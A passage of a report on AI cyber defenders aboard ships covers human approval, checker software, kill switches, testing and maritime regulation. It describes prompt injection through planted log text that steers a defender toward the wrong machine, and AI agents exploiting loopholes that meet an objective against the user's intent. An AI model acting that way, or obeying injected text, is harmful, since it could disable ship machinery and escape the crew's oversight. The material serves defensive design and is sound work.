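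*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the stronger results came from paid online participants with little stake in the answer. Chief engineers, who have a large stake in their engines, may therefore be somewhat less prone to it. But Bono's participants were also professionals doing a familiar job, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

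The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An officer who can approve containment with one tap but must write an explanation to reject it is therefore likely to approve it too often.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated warnings, especially false ones. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, in which security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of these and considered 83% of alerts false.

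At the rates in the earlier fleet example, a ship with 200 machines has about two false alarms a day and one true alarm about every five days. The crew could read every request to approve a defensive action and still learn that the answer is nearly always no. A security centre serving 60 such ships would receive about 120 false alarms a day.

Software developers already approve many AI actions, and their experience is discouraging. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most requests may have been harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. However, only 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed for the same paper believed they read requests carefully.

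*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval request did not explain what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often approval prevented harm.

An owner could use another AI system to reduce the number of approval requests, but that system may filter out real attacks. In Canale's simulation, language models removed about 90% of false alarms but left 31–44% of the detected attacks without any alert. A fixed policy that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people worked much better. When a fuller system used that policy, the model filtered out none of the attacks it handled in three simulated environments, but it filtered out four in three new ones.

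Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every hidden alert for later audit and requiring people to review a sample regularly. An owner could also send the crew practice requests, some deliberately wrong, and count how many they approve. This would measure $a$ and $b$ for the people who would decide in a real incident, although frequent tests would add to their workload.

### What an approval request should show

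If approvers see only the defender's summary, they are unlikely to notice errors in it, because whatever misled the defender has probably distorted the summary too. An approver who accepts every such summary has a $b$ of 1, so approval delays containment without preventing any mistakes.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the request itself matters. In one example, a user allows an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the right auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the file was made.

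The team recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
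| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More evidence clearly helped. The benefit of organising it is less certain, because the margin of error for the difference between the last two versions includes zero. The best screen added only about 17 seconds to the median decision, which is little compared with the time it may take to reach an engineer, but people using it still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests on each of the two most detailed screens. This could be a problem on a ship, where cutting off a server may affect the controller for a pump that cools the engine.

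Evidence that is easy to check can also make an AI system more useful. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports but could not change any system. The team added screenshots of the original sources, and analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of cases. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The reuse rate shows that analysts accepted the output, but it does not show whether they would have caught an error in it.

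*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when the answer is easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A security centre could show an analyst the log entries before the proposed containment, though this would take longer.

The next table applies these findings to a request to isolate an engine controller in a narrow channel.

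| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Isolate machinery controller 2 from the control network |
| Original evidence | Three log entries with their times, and access to the full log |
| Ship functions affected | The bridge lever will stop working; the engine should keep its last speed; steering should continue |
| Current situation | Pilot aboard; nobody at the local engine controls |
| Risk of waiting | An intruder might change the engine's speed; no sign of this so far |
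| How to undo it | Reconnect at the engine control room panel; the crew last practised this in March without the satellite link |
| Time left | Four minutes; if nobody answers, the controller stays connected |

Several of these items come from existing proposals. Kang and colleagues want the approver to see the affected equipment, the uncertainty, the consequences and whether the action is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that must prepare a way to undo every action it proposes. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes requiring an AI system to justify containment with log records and predict the harm of doing nothing.

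Ordinary software should fill in as much of the approval screen as possible from logs and an up-to-date list of dependencies. If a language model writes the entry for affected functions, the approver is again relying on a summary. Hossain and colleagues used separate monitoring software for this. In their tests it detected 89.2% of harmful requests, and it would have given the approver no warning about the other 10.8%.

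The screen also needs to show what happened after approval. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the decision separately from the result, because an approved action can still fail. Otherwise, an engineer might believe that an infected controller was isolated when a firewall error had left it connected.

### Speed and safety

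Supporters of autonomous response argue that people are too slow to counter automated attacks. *AI Vulnerabilities Pose Growing Risk to Maritime Sector*, a Security Today article on research by the security vendor Cydome, claims that AI-driven tools can target a system within 15 minutes of someone detecting a flaw. This mainly supports faster updates, since it doesn't show how quickly an intruder moves once inside a ship's systems. Canale's 20-minute difference in containment times is more relevant, although it comes from a simulation.

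Others argue that people are essential where safety is at stake. At a 2025 webinar covered by Riviera, Ron Fabela of ABS Consulting said that AI can know what is happening but doesn't understand how or why, and that human operators supply the context. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. The experiments on automation bias weaken this case but do not refute it, because an approver who makes mistakes may still have information the AI defender lacks, such as that the ship is in a channel.

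The CyberScoop commentary *Why transparent AI agents matter more than you think* argues that containment must be automatic when an attacker has manipulated an AI agent, but also that humans keep final control over response actions. These claims are compatible only if they apply to different actions, or if someone has approved the automatic ones in advance.

Sorting defensive actions by their consequences settles much of the dispute over human approval, though people disagree about which actions should require it. *SENTINEL-RL* automates evidence collection and requires a person to approve any configuration change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would also automate reversible containment. A shipowner could approve email quarantine in advance, allow time for a person to veto actions on office computers, and require approval from someone aboard before the defender isolates machinery controls.

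Ghanem's results suggest that a defender can keep many attackers from reaching a physical process without the power to block critical traffic on its own. He simulated 1,000 attacks on a small factory where every defence needed approval to block such traffic. Attackers reached the physical process in 24.7% of attacks against fixed basic defences, 7.1% against defences that followed simple rules, and 3.3% against a trained defender. The trained defender responded early with measures such as extra login checks, closer monitoring and decoy files. However, a factory can often stop production safely, and the simulation did not include a ship that needed its engine.

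The hardest case is an intruder changing the engine's settings while the ship is in a narrow channel, because there is the least time to get approval. Before the passage, the master and chief engineer could give the defender permission to isolate the engine controller if its settings changed without an order from the bridge, provided an engineer was already at the local controls. That permission would end when the ship left the channel.

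## Technical limits on the defender and return to manual control

If a master lets the defender isolate the engine controller during one passage, something has to revoke that permission when the passage ends. An instruction to a language model is too weak, because the model may fail to follow it or may follow an intruder's text instead. Separate software or hardware that the defender cannot change needs to enforce the limit. The available designs come from office networks and general guidance on industrial equipment, so applying them to ships takes some inference.

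### Limits the defender cannot change

In a common design, the AI defender can only propose actions. A separate program, the checker, compares each proposal with fixed rules, and only the checker has the login for the ship's switches and firewalls. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test networks by attacking them, borrows the argument for this design from operating-system security. If every command has to pass through the checker, no command that breaks the rules can run. This is true even when an attacker controls the model, because the model can still only propose actions.

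That is a logical argument, not a test result. It fails if there is another route to the equipment, such as an administrator's password saved on the defender's computer, if the rules are wrong, or if an intruder takes over the checker. The checker therefore needs its own well-protected machine. *AGATE* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents that relies on the host computer's security controls for that protection.

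*SOCpilot* (2026), a system that checks proposed incident responses, uses a rule engine instead of a second language model. The engine gives the same answer to the same proposal every time, even after a provider updates the model, and records which rule each rejected proposal broke. The text that misled the first model might also mislead a second.

The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions. In *PocketAgents* (2026), each defence agent has a manifest, a file listing the alerts that can start the agent, the actions it may propose and the details it must supply. Ordinary software rejects any proposal that doesn't conform to the manifest. A ship's manifest could let the defender disconnect office computers but include no command for the engine controllers. If deceived, the defender could not isolate a controller directly, but it could still disconnect the wrong office computer.

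The defender might also reach a forbidden result through a permitted action, for example by disabling a network switch that the controller depends on. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warned in August that AI agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. The rules therefore have to cover every machine an action affects, including those it doesn't name.

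Using separate logins for reading and acting limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, recommends splitting agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". An intruder who steals the reading login gets a map of the ship's network but cannot disconnect anything. The reading agent can still pass on a false request, however, and a stolen acting login is still dangerous. The guidance therefore recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

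The separation can be physical on the machinery network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, favours designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. With a strictly one-way link, even a fully compromised defender could not send a command to an engine controller. The defender also could not contain an intruder on the OT network, so the crew would have to do that.

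Capping how many actions a defender can take on its own in a given period limits how far a mistake can spread. Agent-Lock, Addington's prototype checker, refers a fourth medium-risk action within a minute to a person. This kind of limit stops a sudden wave of disconnections, but a defender that took three such actions a minute would never trigger it and could cut off all 200 machines on a ship in about 67 minutes. An owner would also need an hourly or daily cap, which the defender might use up while responding to a real, fast-spreading infection.

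A rule can also depend on what the ship is doing, for example by forbidding the defender to isolate propulsion control while the ship is manoeuvring. The checker then needs a reliable way to detect manoeuvring. It could read speed and position from the navigation network, but attackers can falsify both. A switch on the bridge, wired directly to the checker, is harder to falsify, but an officer may forget to turn it. A safer design would use both sources and refuse the isolation if either indicated manoeuvring or if the checker received no signal. This prevents the badly timed isolation in the channel scenario. However, an intruder who knows the rule can predict when the defender will not isolate the engine controller, so the crew still needs someone at the local controls.

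### Checking the evidence behind an action

A permitted action can still target the wrong machine. For example, an intruder could use an infected office computer to write text into a log, causing a language model to propose disconnecting the satellite router instead of that computer. An evidence check compares the proposed target with the alert. It rejects the proposal if the network switch recorded the office computer's identity in a field that outsiders cannot write to.

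This kind of check prevented harmful firewall changes in Nguyen's case study. It keeps free text from determining the target, but does not help if an attacker has forged the trusted field or if the defender misjudges accurate data. A short list of machines that the defender may never block, such as the satellite router, would help in some of those cases.

Two other checks cover the evidence more broadly. *SENTINEL-RL* does not let its agent give a final verdict until it has evidence from at least two distinct sources. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor outside the agent tracks which messages and tool results influenced each proposed action, so that rules can block actions that depend on untrusted material. A strict version of such a rule would leave a defender unable to act, because almost everything it investigates includes data from a possible attacker.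 Checking individual fields is more practical for containment.

### Agent-Lock

Addington presented Agent-Lock at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It works in three stages:

1. Software removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction in untrusted log fields, and labels each field with its source.
2. The language model fills in a fixed form with the action, the target, the supporting evidence and a plan for undoing the action. A rule engine compares the form with records of important machines, user roles and approved maintenance, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person.
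3. The engine checks the sequence of actions against the caps, and blocks any sequence that would cut off monitoring or login systems.

Agent-Lock always blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, and treats any machine missing from its records as critical. Addington proves that altering one log entry cannot get around this rule. Altering more entries would not work either, because the rule depends only on the action and the list of critical machines. The proof assumes that the list is correct and that each action has only its expected effects. The second assumption could fail on a ship if disconnecting an ordinary switch also cut off the engine controller behind it.

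For less critical machines, Agent-Lock scores its trust in each source of evidence from 0 to 1. After each outcome, it updates the score $\tau$ as follows:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\tau + \eta\,g$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the outcome was good and 0 if it was bad, and $\eta$ sets how fast the score changes. In a hypothetical example, a sensor starts at 0.9, $\eta$ is 0.1, and disruptive actions require a score of 0.8. Two bad outcomes lower the score to 0.729, and the defender can no longer use that sensor to justify an isolation. This is sensible if the sensor is faulty, but an intruder could provoke two false alarms to discredit a working one.

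In Addington's sample rule, the evidence check looks up the trust score of the source that the model names in the form it fills out. A deceived model could pass this check by naming a trusted source, so the checker also needs to open the cited record and confirm that it supports the action.

One version in the tests checked only whether the model had filled in the form correctly. It helped little, because the model can fill in the form correctly for a harmful action. In cases with planted instructions or falsified logs, the unrestricted agent took a harmful or incorrect action 22% of the time, the form-only version 18%, and the full system never. The full system's checks added an average delay of 54 milliseconds.

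In a separate test of 10 cases with planted instructions, none succeeded against the full system, but eight did when Addington switched off the check on trusted sources. This result is hard to reconcile with the 18% rate, because eight successes would be more than half of the 15 cases behind that figure, and the form-only version also had no check on sources. Addington does not explain the difference.

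The zeros are also limited evidence of reliability, because even a system with a true failure rate of 18% would have about a 5% chance of passing 15 independent cases. The experiments tested the checks that apply to individual proposals but not those that apply to sequences of proposals, which matter most when a defender cuts off one machine after another.

### Consistency checks and digital twins

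Some researchers use a model's disagreement with itself as a warning. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, had a model propose three actions at each step and predict how many more steps recovery would take after each one. From these predictions, $T_1$ to $T_N$, and their average $\bar{T}$, they calculated a consistency score:

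$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar{T})^2\right)$$

They set $N$ to 3, $\beta$ to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.9. If the model predicts 4, 4 and 4 steps, the score is 1 and the system chooses an action. If it predicts 4, 4 and 5, the score is about 0.82, and the system requests outside feedback before trying again.

The team chose the threshold using 100 cases in which they knew the model's choice was useless. The threshold should let through at most 5% of useless choices if new incidents resemble those cases, but an attacker has a strong incentive to create an incident that doesn't.

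In 25 incidents from land networks, recovery with the smaller model took an average of 12 actions, compared with 16.2 for the best of three much larger models. When the smaller model could not abstain, its rate of useless actions rose from 2% to 6%. The study did not measure time, so it does not show whether recovery was faster.

A consistency check compares the model's three proposals, so it can catch guesses that vary but not a mistake repeated in all three. Planted text could cause such a mistake by steering every proposal towards the same healthy machine. The consistency score also does not account for whether the ship needs that machine unless the owner adds a rule about it.

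Feedback could come from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network on which the system can try an action first. For a ship, a twin might show that isolating a data server would make the operator consoles search for a backup. Hammar and colleagues propose using a twin, but in their tests the feedback was instead a written explanation of whether the action was effective. Building an accurate twin of a ship and updating it after every refit would take considerable work. An owner could reduce the delay during an incident by trying every permitted action on the twin in advance.

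The model can instead simulate the results itself, which takes less computation. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, did this with a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware, which would suit a ship with an unreliable satellite link. They report recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of larger models.

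They also prove that the simulation will reject useless actions if at least one proposal is useful and

$$\delta > 2\eta J(\tilde{J}+1)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from a useful action, and $J$ and $\tilde{J}$ are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. The model's prediction error, $\eta$, ranges from 0 to 2. If a useful action saves one step and recovery takes up to 12, the guarantee requires an error below about 0.003. A model is unlikely to predict an intruder's behaviour that well. The method may still work without the guarantee, but Hammar and colleagues call the filtering imperfect.

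### Containment that ends by itself

A time limit on containment is more dependable if the checker or the network switch runs the timer, because then a crashed or hijacked defender cannot extend it. If the defender disconnects an operator console for ten minutes and nobody extends the isolation, the switch reconnects the console. The checker must also count repeated isolations, or a faulty defender could disconnect the console again each time the timer expires.

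The machine may still be infected when the time runs out. Where the equipment allows it, the timer could therefore restore only the traffic the ship needs, such as engine orders and readings, and keep everything else blocked. This would give an intruder fewer ways to spread than restoring all traffic, but it would not stop an intruder who was already sending false engine orders.

Reconnecting a machine does not always restore it to normal operation. A controller may have switched to local control or stored an alarm that an engineer must clear, and some equipment may need a restart. Engineers should determine what each machine needs after reconnection before the owner describes an action as reversible.

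### Stopping the defender and recording its actions

In July 2026, ASD (2026) recommended that organisations have ways to interrupt or halt AI agents. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* also calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. On a ship, a stop control should not depend on the satellite link, the defender's software or the network the defender protects. A physical switch in the engine control room could disconnect the checker from the equipment it commands but leave the sensors recording.

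That switch would stop new actions but not undo old ones. If it automatically reconnected every isolated machine, someone who used it to correct one mistaken isolation could also reconnect several machines that an intruder had compromised. The switch also needs an alarm, so that nobody can disable the defender unnoticed.

After stopping the defender, the crew needs a trustworthy record of what the defender did. *SENTINEL-RL* records the network state, the chosen action, the time and the policy version for every decision. The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. CISA adds that the AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so investigators can tell its actions from the crew's.

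On a ship, a separate recorder could accept new entries but block changes to old ones. It could also store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match. An intruder who controlled the recorder could recalculate all the codes, so the ship should regularly send the latest one ashore. These measures make tampering easier to detect, but the recorder would still preserve false information from a compromised sensor.

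### Running the ship without the defender

CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and that owners plan how to bypass a failed AI system. On a ship, the fallback must not depend on the network that the defender can cut off. A control panel beside the engine will not work as a fallback if it sends its commands through a switch that the defender has isolated. The crew also needs local gauges and a telephone or radio that works without that network.

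Manual control depends on skill as well as equipment. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the skills people need during a failure. It suggests training people to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. For example, an engineer who suspects a false cooling reading might check the temperature with a handheld thermometer.

The following order for disabling a suspect defender is an illustration, not a published procedure. Each ship would need to adapt it.

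1. **Secure control of the ship.** The bridge reduces risk where it can, for example by slowing down or requesting a tug, and engineers take over at the local controls.
2. **Stop new actions.** An engineer uses the stop control and leaves the sensors and recorder running.
3. **Revoke the defender's access.** Someone disables its acting logins and remote connections from a computer it does not manage, since a thief could use those logins elsewhere.
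4. **List what it changed.** The crew notes every isolated machine, blocked address and disabled account, and copies the logs before restarting anything.
5. **Get independent advice.** The master contacts the company by a route that the defender and its shore centre do not control.
6. **Restore essential functions one at a time.** Engineers start with whatever the ship needs most, usually power, steering and propulsion. They check each machine before reconnecting it, and keep local control until the bridge has tested its own.
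7. **Bring the defender back without power to act.** It restarts from a known good version and can only make recommendations until someone has explained the fault.

If the engine is already responding to false orders, an engineer may have to press the stop control and take over locally at the same time. The defender may also have been right about the intruder, so during the third step the crew could disconnect the office network from the machinery network by hand. This would give some protection while the defender is off.

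### Six actions and their limits

This table illustrates how an owner might combine the limits. The times and numbers are invented, and any row could differ depending on a ship's wiring.

| Action | Consequence if mistaken | How to reverse it | Required authority | Limit enforced by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | The ship loses contact with one service | The block expires after 24 hours, or an officer removes it | Advance approval | Never the satellite provider or shore team |
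| Disconnect an office computer | Paperwork waits | An officer reconnects it from a panel aboard | Five-minute veto period | Three an hour |
| Disable a crew account | Someone loses access to email, alarms or controls | The master uses a sealed emergency login | Master or security centre | Never the last working engineer's account |
| Close the link between the office and machinery networks | Reports and remote maintenance stop | An engineer reopens it | Advance approval from the chief engineer | Only if the crew has tested the machinery without the link |
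| Disconnect one of two operator consoles | The engineers lose their spare | It reconnects after ten minutes unless an engineer extends the isolation | Duty engineer | Refused if the other console is not working |
| Isolate a machinery controller | The bridge may lose remote control of the engine | Engineers reconnect and test it while keeping local control | Master and chief engineer | Refused while manoeuvring unless an engineer is at the local controls |

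If the master and chief engineer approve the last action in advance for a passage, the checker must still enforce the same conditions. CISA's stricter guidance is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for OT.

### Testing before the defender may act

CISA recommends testing AI systems first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in live operation. For a ship, this could mean testing the defender in a simulator, then on a spare controller and console ashore, and finally aboard in recommendation-only mode. Engineers would judge each proposed action against what the ship was doing at the time.

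If the defender proposes no harmful action during a 30-day trial on one ship, it could still propose one on up to about 9.5% of days ($1-0.05^{1/30}$, at 95% confidence). The same result on 60 similar ships would lower that limit to about 0.17% if the ships' errors were independent. Ships with the same model may make the same errors, so the real limit could be higher. A recommendation-only trial also cannot reveal the side effects of containment, because the defender never disconnects anything.

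Replaying recorded incidents shows whether the defender would have found the intruder and chosen a reasonable response. Addington suggests repeating these replays whenever someone changes the checker's rules. But the intruder in a recording cannot react to being cut off, so testers need a simulator or real equipment to test how the defender handles that reaction.

To test the defender with false evidence, testers can plant misleading text in the ship's logs, falsify an address and make two sensors repeat the same error. They should also test the checker without the model by sending it every forbidden action directly. If the checker allows one, the limit depended on the model behaving well. Testing with planted text alone could miss that fault, because the model might have resisted that particular text.

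Next, testers can disconnect the satellite link, the ship-state signal and the checker's power, separately and together. They need to know whether the defender stops acting, whether existing isolations still expire, and whether the crew can reverse them without help from shore. Some of these tests could disable real machinery, so they should be run in port or on equipment ashore.

Drills test the people as well as the equipment. The crew could practise the seven steps at night, without the usual console or the person who knows the system best. The Dali's crew had only minutes, so an owner should record how long engineers take to gain local control, not just whether they succeed.

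ASD and the Five Eyes guidance both recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, and the Five Eyes guidance also advises reducing it after failures. An owner might first let the defender block outside addresses, then allow one more action at a time. After a refit or a model update, the defender should return to recommendation-only mode until it passes the tests again, because its earlier results may no longer apply.

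## What maritime and cybersecurity rules require

The owner of a defender that has passed its tests still has to check whether the rules allow it to act. The rules largely forbid autonomous response on the machinery networks of new merchant ships. On older ships and on office networks, the binding rules mostly let the owner decide whether to allow it.

### New ships: IACS UR E26 and E27

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect ships to check that they meet them. A merchant ship without a society's certificate can rarely get insurance or trade internationally. The main societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members all apply its Unified Requirements.

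IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), known as UR E26, applies to ships whose owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. It covers passenger ships, and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, on international voyages. Navies may use it as guidance. IACS's companion document, *UR E27* (2023), covers the equipment on board.

E26 permits but does not require intrusion detection on the networks that serve propulsion, steering, electrical power and other essential systems. The supplier of each control system must qualify the detector, and the classification society must verify it. The detector must also be "passive and not activate protection functions that may affect the performance of the CBS". A CBS is a computer-based system, such as an engine controller.

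An AI defender can meet this condition if it only raises alerts or recommends actions, but not if it isolates an engine controller by itself, even when the alert is correct. The master of a ship built to E26 therefore could not give the defender advance permission to isolate the controller during a narrow passage. The defender could recommend isolating it, but an engineer would have to do so.

The rules still allow some automatic protection. E26 requires protection against excessive traffic and unauthorised devices, so a network switch may still reject an unknown laptop under a fixed rule. E26 also does not cover ordinary office computers or crew internet, although it does cover their connections to the ship's control systems.

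The wording is less clear about a defender that closes the link between the office and machinery networks. A strictly passive detector could not do this. But E26 also requires each security zone, a group of systems with the same security requirements, to keep working when cut off from the others, so closing the link should not affect the machinery. An owner who wants to automate this step should get the classification society's agreement first.

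Several other provisions affect what a defender can do and how much harm a mistake would cause.

| Subject | What E26 requires | What it means for an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The crew can cut off a zone where the response plan calls for it, for example with a marked switch; the shipyard tests each zone without its outside connections | The effects of isolating a whole zone are known in advance, but not those of isolating one machine inside it |
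| Manual operation | Essential local controls work with every network connection removed | A mistaken isolation should leave engineers able to run the engine locally |
| Response plan | The owner gives priority to responses that avoid a shutdown or a change to local control | Isolating a propulsion controller should come late in the plan |
| Remote access | Someone responsible on board must accept each connection before it opens | A team or AI model ashore cannot reach the machinery network without the crew's agreement |
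| Remote maintenance | The supplier confirms that it has tested an update; the crew can interrupt the work and restore the earlier version | A supplier cannot silently change a defender that forms part of these systems |

E26 requires one kind of automatic response. If a cyber incident stops a control system from doing its job, the system must fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which the document describes as stable and stopped. It may do this by stopping, disengaging, or handing control to another system or a person. The equipment maker and shipyard design this response in advance, so the requirement does not give an AI defender general permission to isolate machines.

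Stopping is not always safe, as the Dali's automatic engine shutdown showed. Under E26, the right condition may differ between a port approach and the open sea, and the tests check for continued output to essential services. E27 requires equipment to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state during an attack, such as the last known value or no power. The owner needs to know which state the maker chose for a propulsion controller, and whether a disconnection by the defender triggers it.

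E26 is only guidance for ships ordered before July 2024. Since June 2025, ABS, an American classification society, has offered existing ships an optional certificate based on E26. Without one, an older ship may have no E26 limit on autonomous response and no test showing what happens when someone isolates part of its network.

### The US Coast Guard rule

US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets minimum requirements for US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities on the outer continental shelf, and port facilities that federal maritime security law already regulates. It took effect on 16 July 2025, but its duties start at different times:

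- **Since 16 July 2025:** owners and operators must report serious cyber incidents to the National Response Center, the federal government's emergency contact point, as soon as they discover them.
- **By 12 January 2026, and every year after that:** staff must complete cybersecurity training, according to National Law Review's *New Maritime Cybersecurity Era Begins*.
- **By 16 July 2027:** owners and operators must appoint a cybersecurity officer, complete a cybersecurity assessment and submit a cybersecurity plan for Coast Guard approval.

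Insurance Journal's *Safeguarding the Marine Transportation System* (2025) reported that the Coast Guard had asked for comments on delaying implementation for US-flagged vessels by two to five years. When the rule took effect, the US Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) still listed those vessels as covered.

The rule does not require intrusion detection to be passive, so a US terminal may let an AI defender disconnect machines. The terminal must still separate its IT and OT networks, monitor the connections between them, and hold regular drills. The terminal's cybersecurity plan would be a sensible place to list the actions the defender may take and who can reverse them.

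How an AI defender contains an incident can affect whether the operator must report it to the Coast Guard. Operators must report incidents that cause a substantial loss of availability in an important system. If the defender shuts down the terminal operating system to stop a small infection, the shutdown may make the incident reportable. It is less clear whether the operator must report the same shutdown when a false alarm causes it, because the rule defines a cyber incident as harm done "without lawful authority", and the operator authorised the defender.

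This rule does not require foreign ships to have a cybersecurity officer or plan, so it would not have required either aboard VL Prosperity or Kohaku. Since February 2024, however, separate US port security regulations have required ships, including foreign ones, to immediately notify the Coast Guard, the FBI and CISA of actual or threatened cyber incidents that endanger a vessel or port.

A ship of any flag bound for a US port must also report any hazardous condition aboard to the Coast Guard. If a defender mistakenly cut off the bridge's engine control near the coast, the master would probably have to report it even if no intruder was involved.

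### The IMO guidelines and the code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, revised its *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* on 28 May 2026. The guidelines are recommendations and do not mention AI. They call for an accountable person with enough authority and expertise, separate IT and OT networks, and a record of how safety-critical systems depend on one another. An owner would need that record to judge what a defender might disable.

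The guidelines connect to the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which is mandatory for most merchant ships on international voyages and requires companies to assess the risks to their ships and establish safeguards. In 2017, IMO urged governments to check, starting in 2021, that companies include cyber risks in this work. A company that gives a defender power over machinery should therefore assess the defender as a hazard as well as a protection.

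Whether an AI defender's mistake counts as a cyber incident depends on which definition is used. The IMO definition covers any occurrence that harms or could harm a computer system, so mistakenly isolating a healthy controller would count. The IACS definition requires an "offensive manoeuvre" and excludes system failures, so the same mistake probably would not count. An owner who plans only for incidents under the IACS definition could have no procedure for handling a defender's mistakes.

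IMO has also adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, and that version would take effect on 1 January 2032.

The MASS Code covers ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including some that carry crews. Installing an AI defender on an ordinary ship would probably not bring the ship under the code. If the defender could control propulsion without a person, though, the owner should ask the flag state (the country that registered the ship) whether the code applies.

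The code, as set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. People managing the ship must be able to override its systems and have enough time and information to take control. Software should be explainable, and the ship should keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days. A neural-network defender could easily keep these records, but its choices might be hard to explain.

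The code does not require approval before every action, and one provision could encourage autonomous response. The ship must have a separate way to cut its connection to the remote control centre if an attacker compromises the centre. It must then enter a planned safe state or let someone take control from elsewhere. On a ship with no crew, software might have to cut the connection. A false alert could then disconnect the ship from the people controlling it, so the planned safe state needs to work without them.

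### Government guidance on AI agents and OT

Security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued non-binding joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. It mainly concerns language-model agents in IT environments, so it does not directly address a machinery-network defender like BMT's.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also recommend human approval wherever a mistake could cause serious harm. Cybersecurity Dive quotes examples including system resets and the deletion of critical records. By this standard, an agent would clearly need approval to isolate a propulsion controller, but usually not to quarantine an email attachment.

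The guidance also warns against checking an agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker may then be able to use a permission that should have expired, such as one to isolate a controller while the ship is in port. The checker should test the permission again before each action.

In July, ASD described AI agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders but recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. It also advised starting with lower-risk uses, which is compatible with automating some containment on a ship's office network.

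CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology applies more directly to machinery and recommends keeping people involved in decisions that affect safety. Neither document is binding, but a court or insurer could still use them to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They will include human oversight, meaning people must be able to understand, override and stop a system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance.

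Most AI defenders on ships will probably fall outside these duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain critical infrastructure, including electricity, water supply and road traffic, but not shipping or ports. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

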